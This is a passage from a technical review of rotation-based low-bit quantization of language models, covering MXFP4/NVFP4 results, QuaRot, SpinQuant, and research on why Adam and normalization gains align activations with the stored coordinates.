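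| Rotation | Largest entry in each block | Error, power-of-two scales | Error, unrestricted scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Block-confined | 8.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Whole-vector | 5.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 | 7 | 0.03 |

The whole-vector rotation lowers the first block's largest entry but almost quadruples the largest entry in each of the other three. Every entry in those blocks now has size 3.75. The power-of-two rule gives them a scale of 0.5, so each entry becomes 7.5, which the format clips to 6. With unrestricted scales, these flat blocks would round exactly, and the whole-vector rotation would have the smallest error of the three options. The flat blocks in this example have values that the scale rule handles badly, so the example shows how harm can arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

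### Measurements on MXFP4

Rotating each block of the residual-stream vector separately is equivalent to multiplying the vector by a block-diagonal orthogonal matrix, so computational invariance still holds and the rotation can be merged into the weights. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) compared this with QuaRot's rotation of the whole vector. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexities with weights and activations in MXFP4. The column headings give the method used to round the weights.

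| Model | 16 bits | RTN, no rotation | RTN, whole-vector | GPTQ, no rotation | GPTQ, whole-vector | GPTQ, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 15.91 | 17.86 | 13.35 | 12.78 | 11.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 10.27 | 13.36 | 9.50 | 9.92 | 9.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 8.23 | 9.56 | 7.68 | 7.68 | 7.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 6.56 | 6.65 | 6.00 | 5.73 | 5.59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.87 | 16.61 | – | 13.94 | 12.80 | 12.15 |
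| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 4.20 | – | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.62 |

With round-to-nearest, the whole-vector rotation raised perplexity in all six models the paper tested this way. The worst case was Llama 2 7B, where it rose from 7.08 to 13.09. With GPTQ, the same rotation helped six of nine models, made no difference to one and harmed two. The paper's description of rotation methods as severely incompatible with MXFP4 therefore fits only the round-to-nearest results.

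The block-confined rotation did better than the whole-vector one in every comparison. Without any learning, it also beat SpinQuant's learned whole-vector rotation on all six models on which the paper compared them. Learning the block rotations lowered perplexity on Llama 3.2 3B from 9.41 to 9.08 but changed it by 0.2 or less on the other five models. In three Llama models, a rotation size of 32, which matches the MXFP4 block size, gave the lowest perplexity.

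Egiazarian and colleagues measured accuracy instead, averaging four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scores 78.93% at 16 bits.

| Weight rounding | Rotation | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | none | 69.32 | 74.73 |
| RTN | whole-vector, random | 62.90 | 74.10 |
| RTN | block-confined | 70.45 | 74.05 |
| GPTQ | none | 70.62 | 75.72 |
| Modified GPTQ | block-confined | 73.65 | 75.84 |

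The whole-vector rotation lowered average accuracy on MXFP4 by 6.4 points. Most of the loss came from grade-school math, where accuracy fell from 67.9% to 56.9%, and MMLU, where it fell from 62.2% to 49.9%. On the two tests of everyday language understanding, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The block-confined rotation improved accuracy slightly when used with plain rounding. The last row's 3-point gain on MXFP4 does not come from rotation alone, because the modified GPTQ also chooses its scales and column order differently.

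### What explains the gap

*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* attributes the harm to the many blocks that contain no outlier. Rotating the whole vector makes the values in these blocks larger, and power-of-two scales represent large values poorly. In a sample of activations from Llama 3 8B, rotation raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%, and it raised the average rounding error in blocks without outliers. The error measurement omits blocks with outliers, where rotation should reduce the error, so it does not show that the total error grew. The power-of-two scale cannot be the only cause either, because a random whole-vector rotation with plain rounding also hurt formats with blocks of 32 values and 16-bit scales, though less.

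Jokar says the gap has been measured but not explained. A simple estimate of the rounding error is the sum of the squares of the blocks' largest entries. If a rotation made every block perfectly flat, this sum would equal the vector's squared length divided by the block size, whether the rotation mixed whole vectors or single blocks. In the example above, the sum is 75.25 for both rotations, yet their errors are 7 and 1. Real rotations do not make blocks perfectly flat, and the two kinds may differ in how flat they make them, but nobody has computed the sum for the models in the published comparison.

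A full explanation would also have to cover SpinQuant's learned rotation, which mixes the whole vector too but scored 69.40% on MXFP4, about the same as no rotation. Rotations of 128 coordinates, which span four MXFP4 blocks, can also help.

Jokar cites an analysis by Ordentlich and Polyanskiy of a value matrix in Llama 3 8B, where large activations tended to meet small weights. Floating-point rounding errors grow with the value, so the largest activation errors were multiplied by small weights and had little effect on the output. A random rotation mixes the coordinates and removes this advantage. On one Llama 3 8B layer, a Hadamard rotation reduced the error of 8-bit integers by the equivalent of 1.6 bits but increased that of 8-bit floating-point numbers by about 0.2 bits. A block-confined rotation would disturb the arrangement less, which may contribute to its advantage on MXFP4, but nobody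 has tested this.

### Why NVFP4 gains little from rotation

For NVFP4, Egiazarian and colleagues offer a clearer explanation. They model unrotated values with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and rotated values with a Gaussian. As the block size G grows, so does the largest value in a typical block, and more of the other values round to zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of the squared length that survives rounding falls as

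- G^(−δ) without rotation
- G^(−δ²) with rotation.

Here δ is half the smallest nonzero level divided by the largest level, which is 1/24 for this grid. Since δ² is smaller than δ, rotation must give the lower error for large enough blocks, but the unrotated values can have the lower error for small ones. In simulations and measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with NVFP4's type of scale, rotation increased the error for small blocks and decreased it for large ones.

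Rotation also reduces NVFP4's precision on outliers somewhat. Without rotation, NVFP4 fits the scale to the block's largest value, so that value is almost as precise as the 8-bit scale. After rotation, the block's error spreads evenly over all its values, including the largest. This affects MXFP4 less, because its power-of-two scale doesn't represent the largest value that precisely even without rotation.

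The measured harm on NVFP4 is small. With plain rounding, the block-confined rotation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and results varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds. The model treats all values as independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, whole-vector and block-confined rotations would produce nearly the same Gaussian values, so the model cannot explain the large gap between them on MXFP4. That gap most likely arises because outliers sit in a few blocks.

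A good size for a rotation depends on how many values share a scale, so smaller rotations are not always better. When each token had a single scale, rotating in blocks of 512 left harmful outliers in the input to Qwen3-4B's down-projection, and narrower blocks leave larger outliers. In three layers of that model, Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured average crest factors of 5.4 to 9.1 with blocks of 128 and 3.8 to 4.0 with a full-width rotation. The examples in a widely used quantization toolkit have blocks of 128.

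### What released models use

Several large 4-bit releases use no rotation, according to Jokar, who examined the developers' documentation and code. Many are mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the weights are in MLPs called experts and each token passes through only a few of them.

| Release | What is stored in 4 bits | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | expert weights, in MXFP4 | none |
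| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | expert weights, as integers | none |
| DeepSeek's 4-bit release (2026) | expert weights and the activations of one attention component | only for those activations |
| Qwen3-32B-AWQ (Alibaba) | weights | none, but rescales coordinates |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct FP4 (Nvidia) | weights and activations, in NVFP4 | none named |
| A Llama model in two versions (Meta) | weights, with 8-bit activations | SpinQuant in one version, none in the other |

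This record is weak evidence against rotation, because most of these models avoid the problem that rotation solves. The three mixture-of-experts releases use 4-bit weights mostly in the experts and keep more sensitive parts, such as attention, at higher precision. Moonshot AI also trained its model with simulated rounding, so the weights could adapt to the rounding. Meta likewise used rotation in the version it quantized after training, but not in the version it trained further with simulated rounding.

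Rotation is more common where activations or the attention cache use few bits. DeepSeek rotates the queries and keys of the component that selects which tokens to attend to, even though it also trained that component with simulated 4-bit rounding. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, applies a Hadamard transform by default whenever it quantizes the cache and the head size is a multiple of 64. Nvidia's NVFP4 release, the exception in the table, has no named rotation, which is consistent with the small effect rotations have in that format.

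Nvidia also trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 from the start. Nvidia rotated only the inputs to the matrix multiplications that calculate the weyights' gradients, because rotating the inputs to the other matrix multiplications made the model worse.

### Lower perplexity but worse retrieval

A rotation can also do harm that the usual tests don't detect. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained a rotation in the style of SpinQuant, it improved perplexity but made the model worse at retrieving information from its prompt.

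They wrote their own version of the method instead of using SpinQuant's code. They learned one rotation for all inputs from the residual stream and a second for the inputs to all the attention output matrices, where SpinQuant learns a separate one for each layer. Starting from QuaRot's Hadamard matrices, they trained both rotations for 400 steps on WikiText-2, using the next-token loss of a model with 4-bit activations and 16-bit weights. The MLP's output matrix kept its fixed Hadamard rotation. At the end, they chose the rotation with the lowest perplexity on held-out text.

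Each retrieval test lists 16 or 64 pairs of random tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair. The model must then produce that pair's second token, which it cannot guess from its knowledge of language. The table shows how the learned rotation changed perplexity and the share of correct answers. "Clipped" means the quantizer capped the largest activations at the threshold that gave the lowest perplexity with the fixed rotation.

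| Model | Activations | Perplexity, fixed rotation | Perplexity, learned rotation | Change, 16 pairs | Change, 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | clipped | 10.86 | 10.62 | −0.036 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | not clipped | 11.99 | 12.12 | +0.029 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | clipped | 10.29 | 9.73 | −0.062 | −0.066 |
| Qwen3-4B | not clipped | 11.82 | 11.67 | −0.025 | – |

In all four comparisons, the rotation with the lower perplexity was worse at retrieval. With clipping and the fixed rotation, Qwen3-1.7B answered 37.8% of the 16-pair items and 10.6% of the 64-pair items correctly. With the learned rotation, it answered about a tenth fewer of the 16-pair items and about a quarter fewer of the 64-pair items correctly.

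These results show that perplexity and random-token retrieval can conflict, but they don't show that users would notice. Perplexity predicted losses on factual questions better than random-token retrieval did, ordering 33 of 34 pairs of settings correctly compared with 27. The learned rotation slightly improved Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions and made no clear difference to Qwen3-1.7B's. The learned rotation was not tested on questions about long documents. The experiments used only two small models, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test items but not for the random starting rotation.

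A second set of experiments added 4-bit weights, rounded with GPTQ, but used only the fixed Hadamard rotation. In Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B, the 4-bit weights lowered 16-pair accuracy by a further 0.055 to 0.066, while perplexity rose by less than 0.4. In Qwen3-1.7B, retrieval accuracy instead rose from 0.378 to 0.414, although the model lost more trivia answers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu have no explanation for this. It is unknown whether a learned rotation still harms retrieval when the weights also use 4 bits.

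### Would another training text or loss avoid this?

The likely cause, which nobody has tested directly, is that the next-token loss averages over all the tokens in encyclopedia articles, and few of those tokens require looking up an arbitrary pair from earlier in the text. The optimizer can then lower the average by allowing larger errors in the parts of the model that perform such lookups. There seem to be few of these parts. In three models with the fixed rotation, restoring the outputs of 30 attention heads to their unquantized values recovered 59–74% of the log-probability that the correct answers had lost.

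Adding retrieval tasks to the training text would give these lookups more weight. This might work, since Shao and colleagues found that rotations tuned on a model's loss adapt to their training text, though possibly with worse results on other text. Changing only the loss seems less promising. Matching the original model's full predictions would penalize more kinds of change than the next-token loss does, but only on the training text. Objectives that flatten the activations without using predictions would not directly trade retrieval for perplexity, but they would not protect retrieval either. An easier precaution is to choose among trained rotations by testing retrieval as well as perplexity.

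### When a quantized model is "essentially unchanged"

A small rise in perplexity is weak evidence that a rotated model keeps its abilities after rounding. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared the rounding error in a rotated Llama 3.2 3B with random Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was almost the same, 8.84 with the rounding error and 8.94 with the noise. But accuracy on trivia questions, which was 56.2% in the original model, fell by 11.6 points with the rounding error and by 36.1 points with the noise.

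Quantization can do more damage that perplexity doesn't reflect when the rotation is left out. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 14.98 with unrotated 6-bit activations and 14.19 with rotated 4-bit ones, but its score on trivia questions fell by 23.0 points without rotation and 11.7 points with it.

Even a carefully tuned model can lose more of one ability than another. With rotated 4-bit activations and the best clipping threshold, Llama 3.2 3B was almost as good as the original at finding information in documents (74.9% compared with 75.3%). But its accuracy on trivia questions, which it had to answer from memory, fell from 56.2% to 50.3%.

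## What the methods share, and what they show about basis alignment

All the methods in the table below first express a model's numbers in new coordinates without changing its function, then delete or round some of those numbers.

| Method | What it rotates | Rotation at run time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIP, QuIP# | each weight matrix separately | online, undone within the same layer | even out the weights |
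| SliceGPT | residual stream, with a new rotation for each block | merged, plus an extra matrix on each skip path | concentrate variance, then delete coordinates |
| QuaRot | residual stream, plus vectors inside the blocks | stream and value rotations merged, the rest online | spread out extreme activations |
| SpinQuant | nearly the same places as QuaRot | as in QuaRot | lower the quantized model's loss |
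| DFRot | residual stream | merged | lower rounding error, especially on tokens with massive activations |
| DartQuant, ConQuR, ThinQuant | residual stream and values | merged, with fixed online rotations elsewhere | make each token's entries more even |
| Block rotation for MXFP4 | each block of the residual stream separately | merged | spread values only among entries that share a scale |

Except for QuIP and QuIP#, these methods all depend on computational invariance, because they rotate the residual stream.

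### Concentrating variance and spreading it

SliceGPT and QuaRot use the same theorem for opposite purposes. SliceGPT moves as much variance as possible into a few coordinates because it then deletes others. Deleting a coordinate loses whatever variance it holds, so deletion works best when some coordinates hold almost none. QuaRot spreads the variance over all the coordinates because it then rounds them with a shared step, which works best when no coordinate is much larger than the others.

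In the two-token example from the SliceGPT section, the rotated vectors are (5, 1) and (5, −1), so the squared values sum to 50 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. A further rotation by the 2×2 Hadamard matrix gives (4.24, 2.83) and (2.83, 4.24), and both sums become 26. Deleting either coordinate now removes half of the total squared length, while deleting the second coordinate before this rotation removed only 4%. But the rotation also halves the squared error from rounding each token to 4 bits with a single step size, from 0.082 to 0.041.

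Jokar calls this reversal the "Great Inversion" and compares it with transform coding, a theory from the 1960s that underlies the JPEG image format. In transform coding, an encoder can give some coordinates more bits than others. At high precision, a coordinate with variance v and b bits has an error proportional to v·2^(−2b). For a fixed total number of bits, the best allocation makes these errors equal, and each is then proportional to the geometric mean of the variances. A rotation cannot change the sum of the variances, but their geometric mean falls as they become more unequal. The error is therefore smallest after a rotation to principal components, as in SliceGPT. Deletion is an extreme form of unequal allocation in which some coordinates get no bits.

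Fast 4-bit matrix multiplication gives every coordinate the same number of bits, so concentrating the variance no longer helps. The next table compares four schemes on the example. Each number is proportional to the error, and numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Scheme | What sets the error | Concentrated (50 and 2) | Spread (26 and 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one coordinate | smallest variance | 2 | 26 |
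| Choose the bits for each coordinate | geometric mean | 10 | 26 |
| Equal bits, a separate step for each coordinate | average | 26 | 26 |
| Equal bits, one shared step | largest variance | 50 | 26 |

With equal bits and separate steps, the rotation makes no difference, so the advantage of spreading comes from the shared step. The last row is a simplification, because real quantizers usually set the step from a token's largest entry. Jokar likewise proves the opposition only for simplified error formulas and illustrates it on a single layer.

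The concentrated and spread versions of a model compute the same function before anything is deleted or rounded, so neither set of coordinates is more truly the one the model works in. Training leaves the weights in a third set, here called the stored coordinates, and it takes experiments to find out whether these are special.

### Anthropic's rotation experiments

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this question in March 2023, before the first of these compression methods appeared. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. In the same model, the kurtosis of the activations fell to about 3 after a random rotation.

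Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes, starting with LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction. They replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The new model performed equally well, and its activations had tails at least as heavy as before.

Numerical precision could also explain basis alignment. Floating-point numbers lose accuracy when a computer adds values of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model. On average, the rotations raised the loss by a tiny fraction of its value of about 3.02 (a perplexity of about 20), much less than the loss varied when the same model was trained from different random seeds.

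The theorem already predicts this result, apart from floating-point error. Training with rotations in place was a stronger test, because the theorem does not predict how well a model will learn. Elhage and colleagues trained two such models:

- In the shared-rotation model, one fixed random rotation separated the stream from all the blocks. The blocks computed in a common set of coordinates, but the stream used a different set.
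- In the independent-rotations model, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own fixed random rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates.

Both models learned as well as the ordinary one. Their loss curves differed slightly early in training, but after about a billion tokens the researchers considered the differences noise.

| Model | Final loss | Kurtosis in the stream | Tails at the MLP's input, in the block's coordinates |
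|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | far above 3 | heavy |
| Shared rotation | same | about 3 | about as heavy as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | same | about 3 | slight, mainly in early layers |

The extreme values thus appeared in the coordinates of the blocks' weights, even when the stream between the blocks used other coordinates. They also depended on many layers sharing coordinates, which Elhage and colleagues call "colluding". The independent-rotations model is the best evidence that good performance does not require basis alignment, because it had very little alignment and still predicted text equally well. The shared-rotation model is weaker evidence, since its blocks still developed outliers in their common coordinates. Both results come from small models, and outliers appear more consistently in larger ones.

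### Adam as the likely cause

With LayerNorm and numerical precision largely ruled out, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, though they did not exclude other causes. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

Adam's first step shows why this depends on the coordinates. On that step, Adam's division leaves only the sign of each gradient component, so a gradient of (3, 4) produces a step along (1, 1). The rotation from the earlier two-dimensional example turns this gradient into (5, 0), for which Adam steps along (1, 0). But rotating the original step gives a different direction, (1.4, −0.2). Ordinary gradient descent steps along the gradient itself, so its step rotates with the coordinates.

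*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation by training GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters with different optimizers. One optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. The architecture and the stored coordinates stay the same. The two versions with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trained eight times as long as the others.

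| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | one for all coordinates | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | one for all coordinates | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one for all coordinates | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one for all coordinates | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one for all coordinates | 26.8 | 3.0 |
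| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The SGD results support the explanation. *S2D* cites another comparison with the same outcome, in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD. OrthoAdam is a cleaner test than SGD because it changes only the coordinates in which Adam works, and perplexity hardly changes.

A separate gain for each coordinate may also cause outliers. In models with these gains, kurtosis was high even under OrthoAdam. The gains let training treat coordinates differently even when the optimizer does not. In these small models, either Adam or separate gains were enough to produce outliers, and Llama models have separate gains.

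All the models in the table use a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little attention to every token. In a longer run with GPT-2-style models of the same size, this change alone lowered kurtosis on the first token from 515 to 175 but left it at about 140 on later tokens. Massive activations are common on the first token. OrthoAdam alone did the opposite, lowering kurtosis to 20 on later tokens but leaving it at 446 on the first. This fits the view that outlier dimensions and massive activations have partly separate causes. In a Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis on later tokens at 170, and only the two changes together lowered it, to 6.9.

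In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues address both causes during training. They replace Adam with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and use one normalization gain for all coordinates.

### What the success of rotation shows

At low precision, ordinary models quantize badly in their stored coordinates and much better after a random rotation. This difference is evidence about training, but the fact that a rotated model still works is not, because computational invariance holds for any weights.

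QuaRot's random rotation greatly reduces rounding error. The error would stay about the same if the stored coordinates were like any others, so the improvement means that a few of them hold an unusually large share of each vector's length. Rounding error is evidence only of this kind of alignment, because features with moderate values could lie exactly along stored coordinates without causing large errors.

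Models trained without strong alignment are a useful check because they should quantize well without rotation. Kaul and colleagues used a simple method to round the weights of two 1.4-billion-parameter models to 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 in the model trained with Adam and the standard softmax, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 in the one trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. The benefit was much smaller in 130-million-parameter Llama-style models, where perplexity rose by 4.1 with the standard setup and by 2.4 with both changes.

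The question of how deep basis alignment goes combines four claims, and the evidence for each is different:

1. The trained function does not need the stored coordinates. For the residual stream, this follows from the theorem, and Anthropic's rotated model confirms it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It applies only to the model before rounding.

2. The trained activations are aligned with the stored coordinates. This is a fact about training, not about the architecture, and changing the optimizer and the gains can largely remove it. A finished model can still depend heavily on the directions along which its outliers lie. Ashkboos and colleagues write that rotation "completely eliminates outlier features", but this is true only of single coordinates.

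3. Some directions hold far more variance than others, in any coordinates. If C is the matrix of average products of the stream's coordinates, rotation turns it into QᵀCQ, which has the same eigenvalues. QuaRot can make the coordinates look alike, but the eigenvalues stay as unequal as before, and SliceGPT depends on that inequality.

4. The neurons inside an MLP have a basis fixed by the nonlinearity. QuaRot rotates their outputs only after that step, so its success there is not evidence that neurons are arbitrary units.

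The second claim explains why zeroing a few outlier dimensions ruins a model but rotating them away does no harm. Zeroing destroys the information in those dimensions, while rotation keeps it and only spreads it across more coordinates. If q_j is row j of Q, the rotated model represents the old coordinate j as the direction q_j, so removing that direction from the rotated stream has exactly the same effect as zeroing coordinate j in the original.

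The inequality in the third claim can be large. It can be measured with the participation ratio, which Thrash and colleagues applied to the entries of a vector. For the eigenvalues λ of the stream's covariance matrix, the ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It estimates how many directions effectively share the variance, and rotating the stream does not change it. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 768 stream coordinates and found an average ratio of about 24 over the first seven layers.

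*S2D* (2026), which proposes a training method that makes models easier to quantize, similarly describes the dominant directions in a model's weights as meaningful but their extreme magnitudes as mostly a product of optimization. The OrthoAdam and independent-rotations models support the point about magnitudes, because they perform well with far smaller outliers. But they do not show that one can simply shrink the outliers in a model that has already learned to use them.

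### Does training benefit from the stored coordinates?

A trained model might not need the coordinates it is stored in, even if they helped it learn. To test whether the coordinates affect learning, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the space in which Adam works in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. A random rotation of all 124 million parameters together slowed GPT-2's training by 16%. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse results when GPT-2 trains under such a rotation.

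These experiments show that Adam benefits from some features of the usual coordinates, but they do not show that the benefit comes specifically from the coordinates of the residual stream. A global rotation mixes parameters from different layers, which a rotation of the stream cannot do. Rotating the stream mixes the weights leading into each neuron in matrices that read from the stream, and the weights leaving each neuron in matrices that write to it. Maes and colleagues tested the two kinds of mixing separately. Mixing incoming weights did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2, while mixing outgoing weights did some harm, though less than a global rotation. Anthropic's independent rotations, which acted directly on the stream, caused no lasting loss.

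When Kaul and colleagues changed only the optimizer, to OrthoAdam, perplexity rose by 0.1 to 0.5 (less than 2%) in GPT-2-style models with 60 and 130 million parameters. They describe this as no loss of performance, but a modest slowdown in training could cause an increase of this size.

Some rotated coordinates are also better for training than the usual ones. Maes and colleagues improved GPT-2's training by rotating each layer's gradients into the basis of their singular vectors, which they recomputed every 200 steps. Gong and colleagues' method, ARO, chooses rotations from the gradients at each step. They report that it trains language models with up to 8 billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They hypothesize that ARO works partly by exploiting the rotational symmetry of the residual stream.

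The coordinates used in training can also affect which function the model ends up computing. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. The two copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices had a relative difference of 56%. This experiment rotated vectors inside attention heads rather than the residual stream, but Adam's step depends on the coordinates in both places. Invariance makes it safe to rotate a finished model, but it doesn't guarantee that rotated copies will learn the same function if they are trained.

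### Directions that matter in any coordinates

Interpretability does not need special coordinates if other directions in the residual stream can serve as references. Two studies from 2026 use the output head, which assigns a direction in the stream to every token in the vocabulary. Rotating the whole model rotates these directions along with the activations, so all the angles between them stay the same.

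Guda removes the direction of the model's predicted token from the stream, then divides the remaining directions by their variance across prompts into a small leading group with the most variance, a second group with less, and the rest. In ten instruction-tuned models tested on a set of short questions, the leading group had an effective size of about four directions, which showed no clear relation to the width of the stream.

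Guda tested whether these groups affect behavior by applying a fixed random rotation within one group, at about 70% of the model's depth, each time the model generated a token. Guda did not adjust the weights to compensate, so the rotation changed the model's function, unlike the rotations in QuaRot or SliceGPT.

| Rotated group | Average position of the first changed token | Continuations that became a different kind of response |
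|---|---|---|
| Leading group | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| Second group | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Random 12 directions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

Rotating the leading group changed the output almost immediately, whereas rotating the second group usually affected only later content. This may be partly because the leading group holds the most variance, so rotating it probably moves the stream vector further than rotating random directions does. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that all the tests used one depth. Guda also emphasizes that the predicted token's direction lies 84–87° from the main directions of variance. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random directions in a stream of 4,096 coordinates are typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

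Oskin ran a better-controlled experiment on five trained models. Rotating the attention values by 10° toward the output directions increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size did. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of averaging it with those of other tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin infers that intermediate content stays away from the output directions because attention would otherwise mix different tokens' predictions. The experiment supports this for attention values in models of 125 million parameters, but it doesn't explain why MLPs also write mostly away from those directions.

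Apart from the output directions, the choice of coordinates seems largely free. Oskin trained models with fixed rotations inserted halfway through the network. Across 25 completed runs with 13 rotations, the models reached about the same quality as ordinary ones, although two further runs failed. Two ordinary models trained from different seeds represented the same concepts along directions about 90° apart, even after Oskin aligned their output directions. This result is compatible with basis alignment because Adam favors the stored coordinates but not any particular one of them, so two models could both be aligned and still use different coordinates for the same concept.

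Oskin also chose a random basis before training and penalized correlations between the stream's coordinates in that basis. Seven of eight runs succeeded. In the layers with the penalty, the remaining correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker in the chosen basis than in other random bases. Accuracy on two language tests stayed within the normal range, and perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. Oskin suggests that training several models in the same prescribed basis would let researchers compare their internal states without first aligning them.
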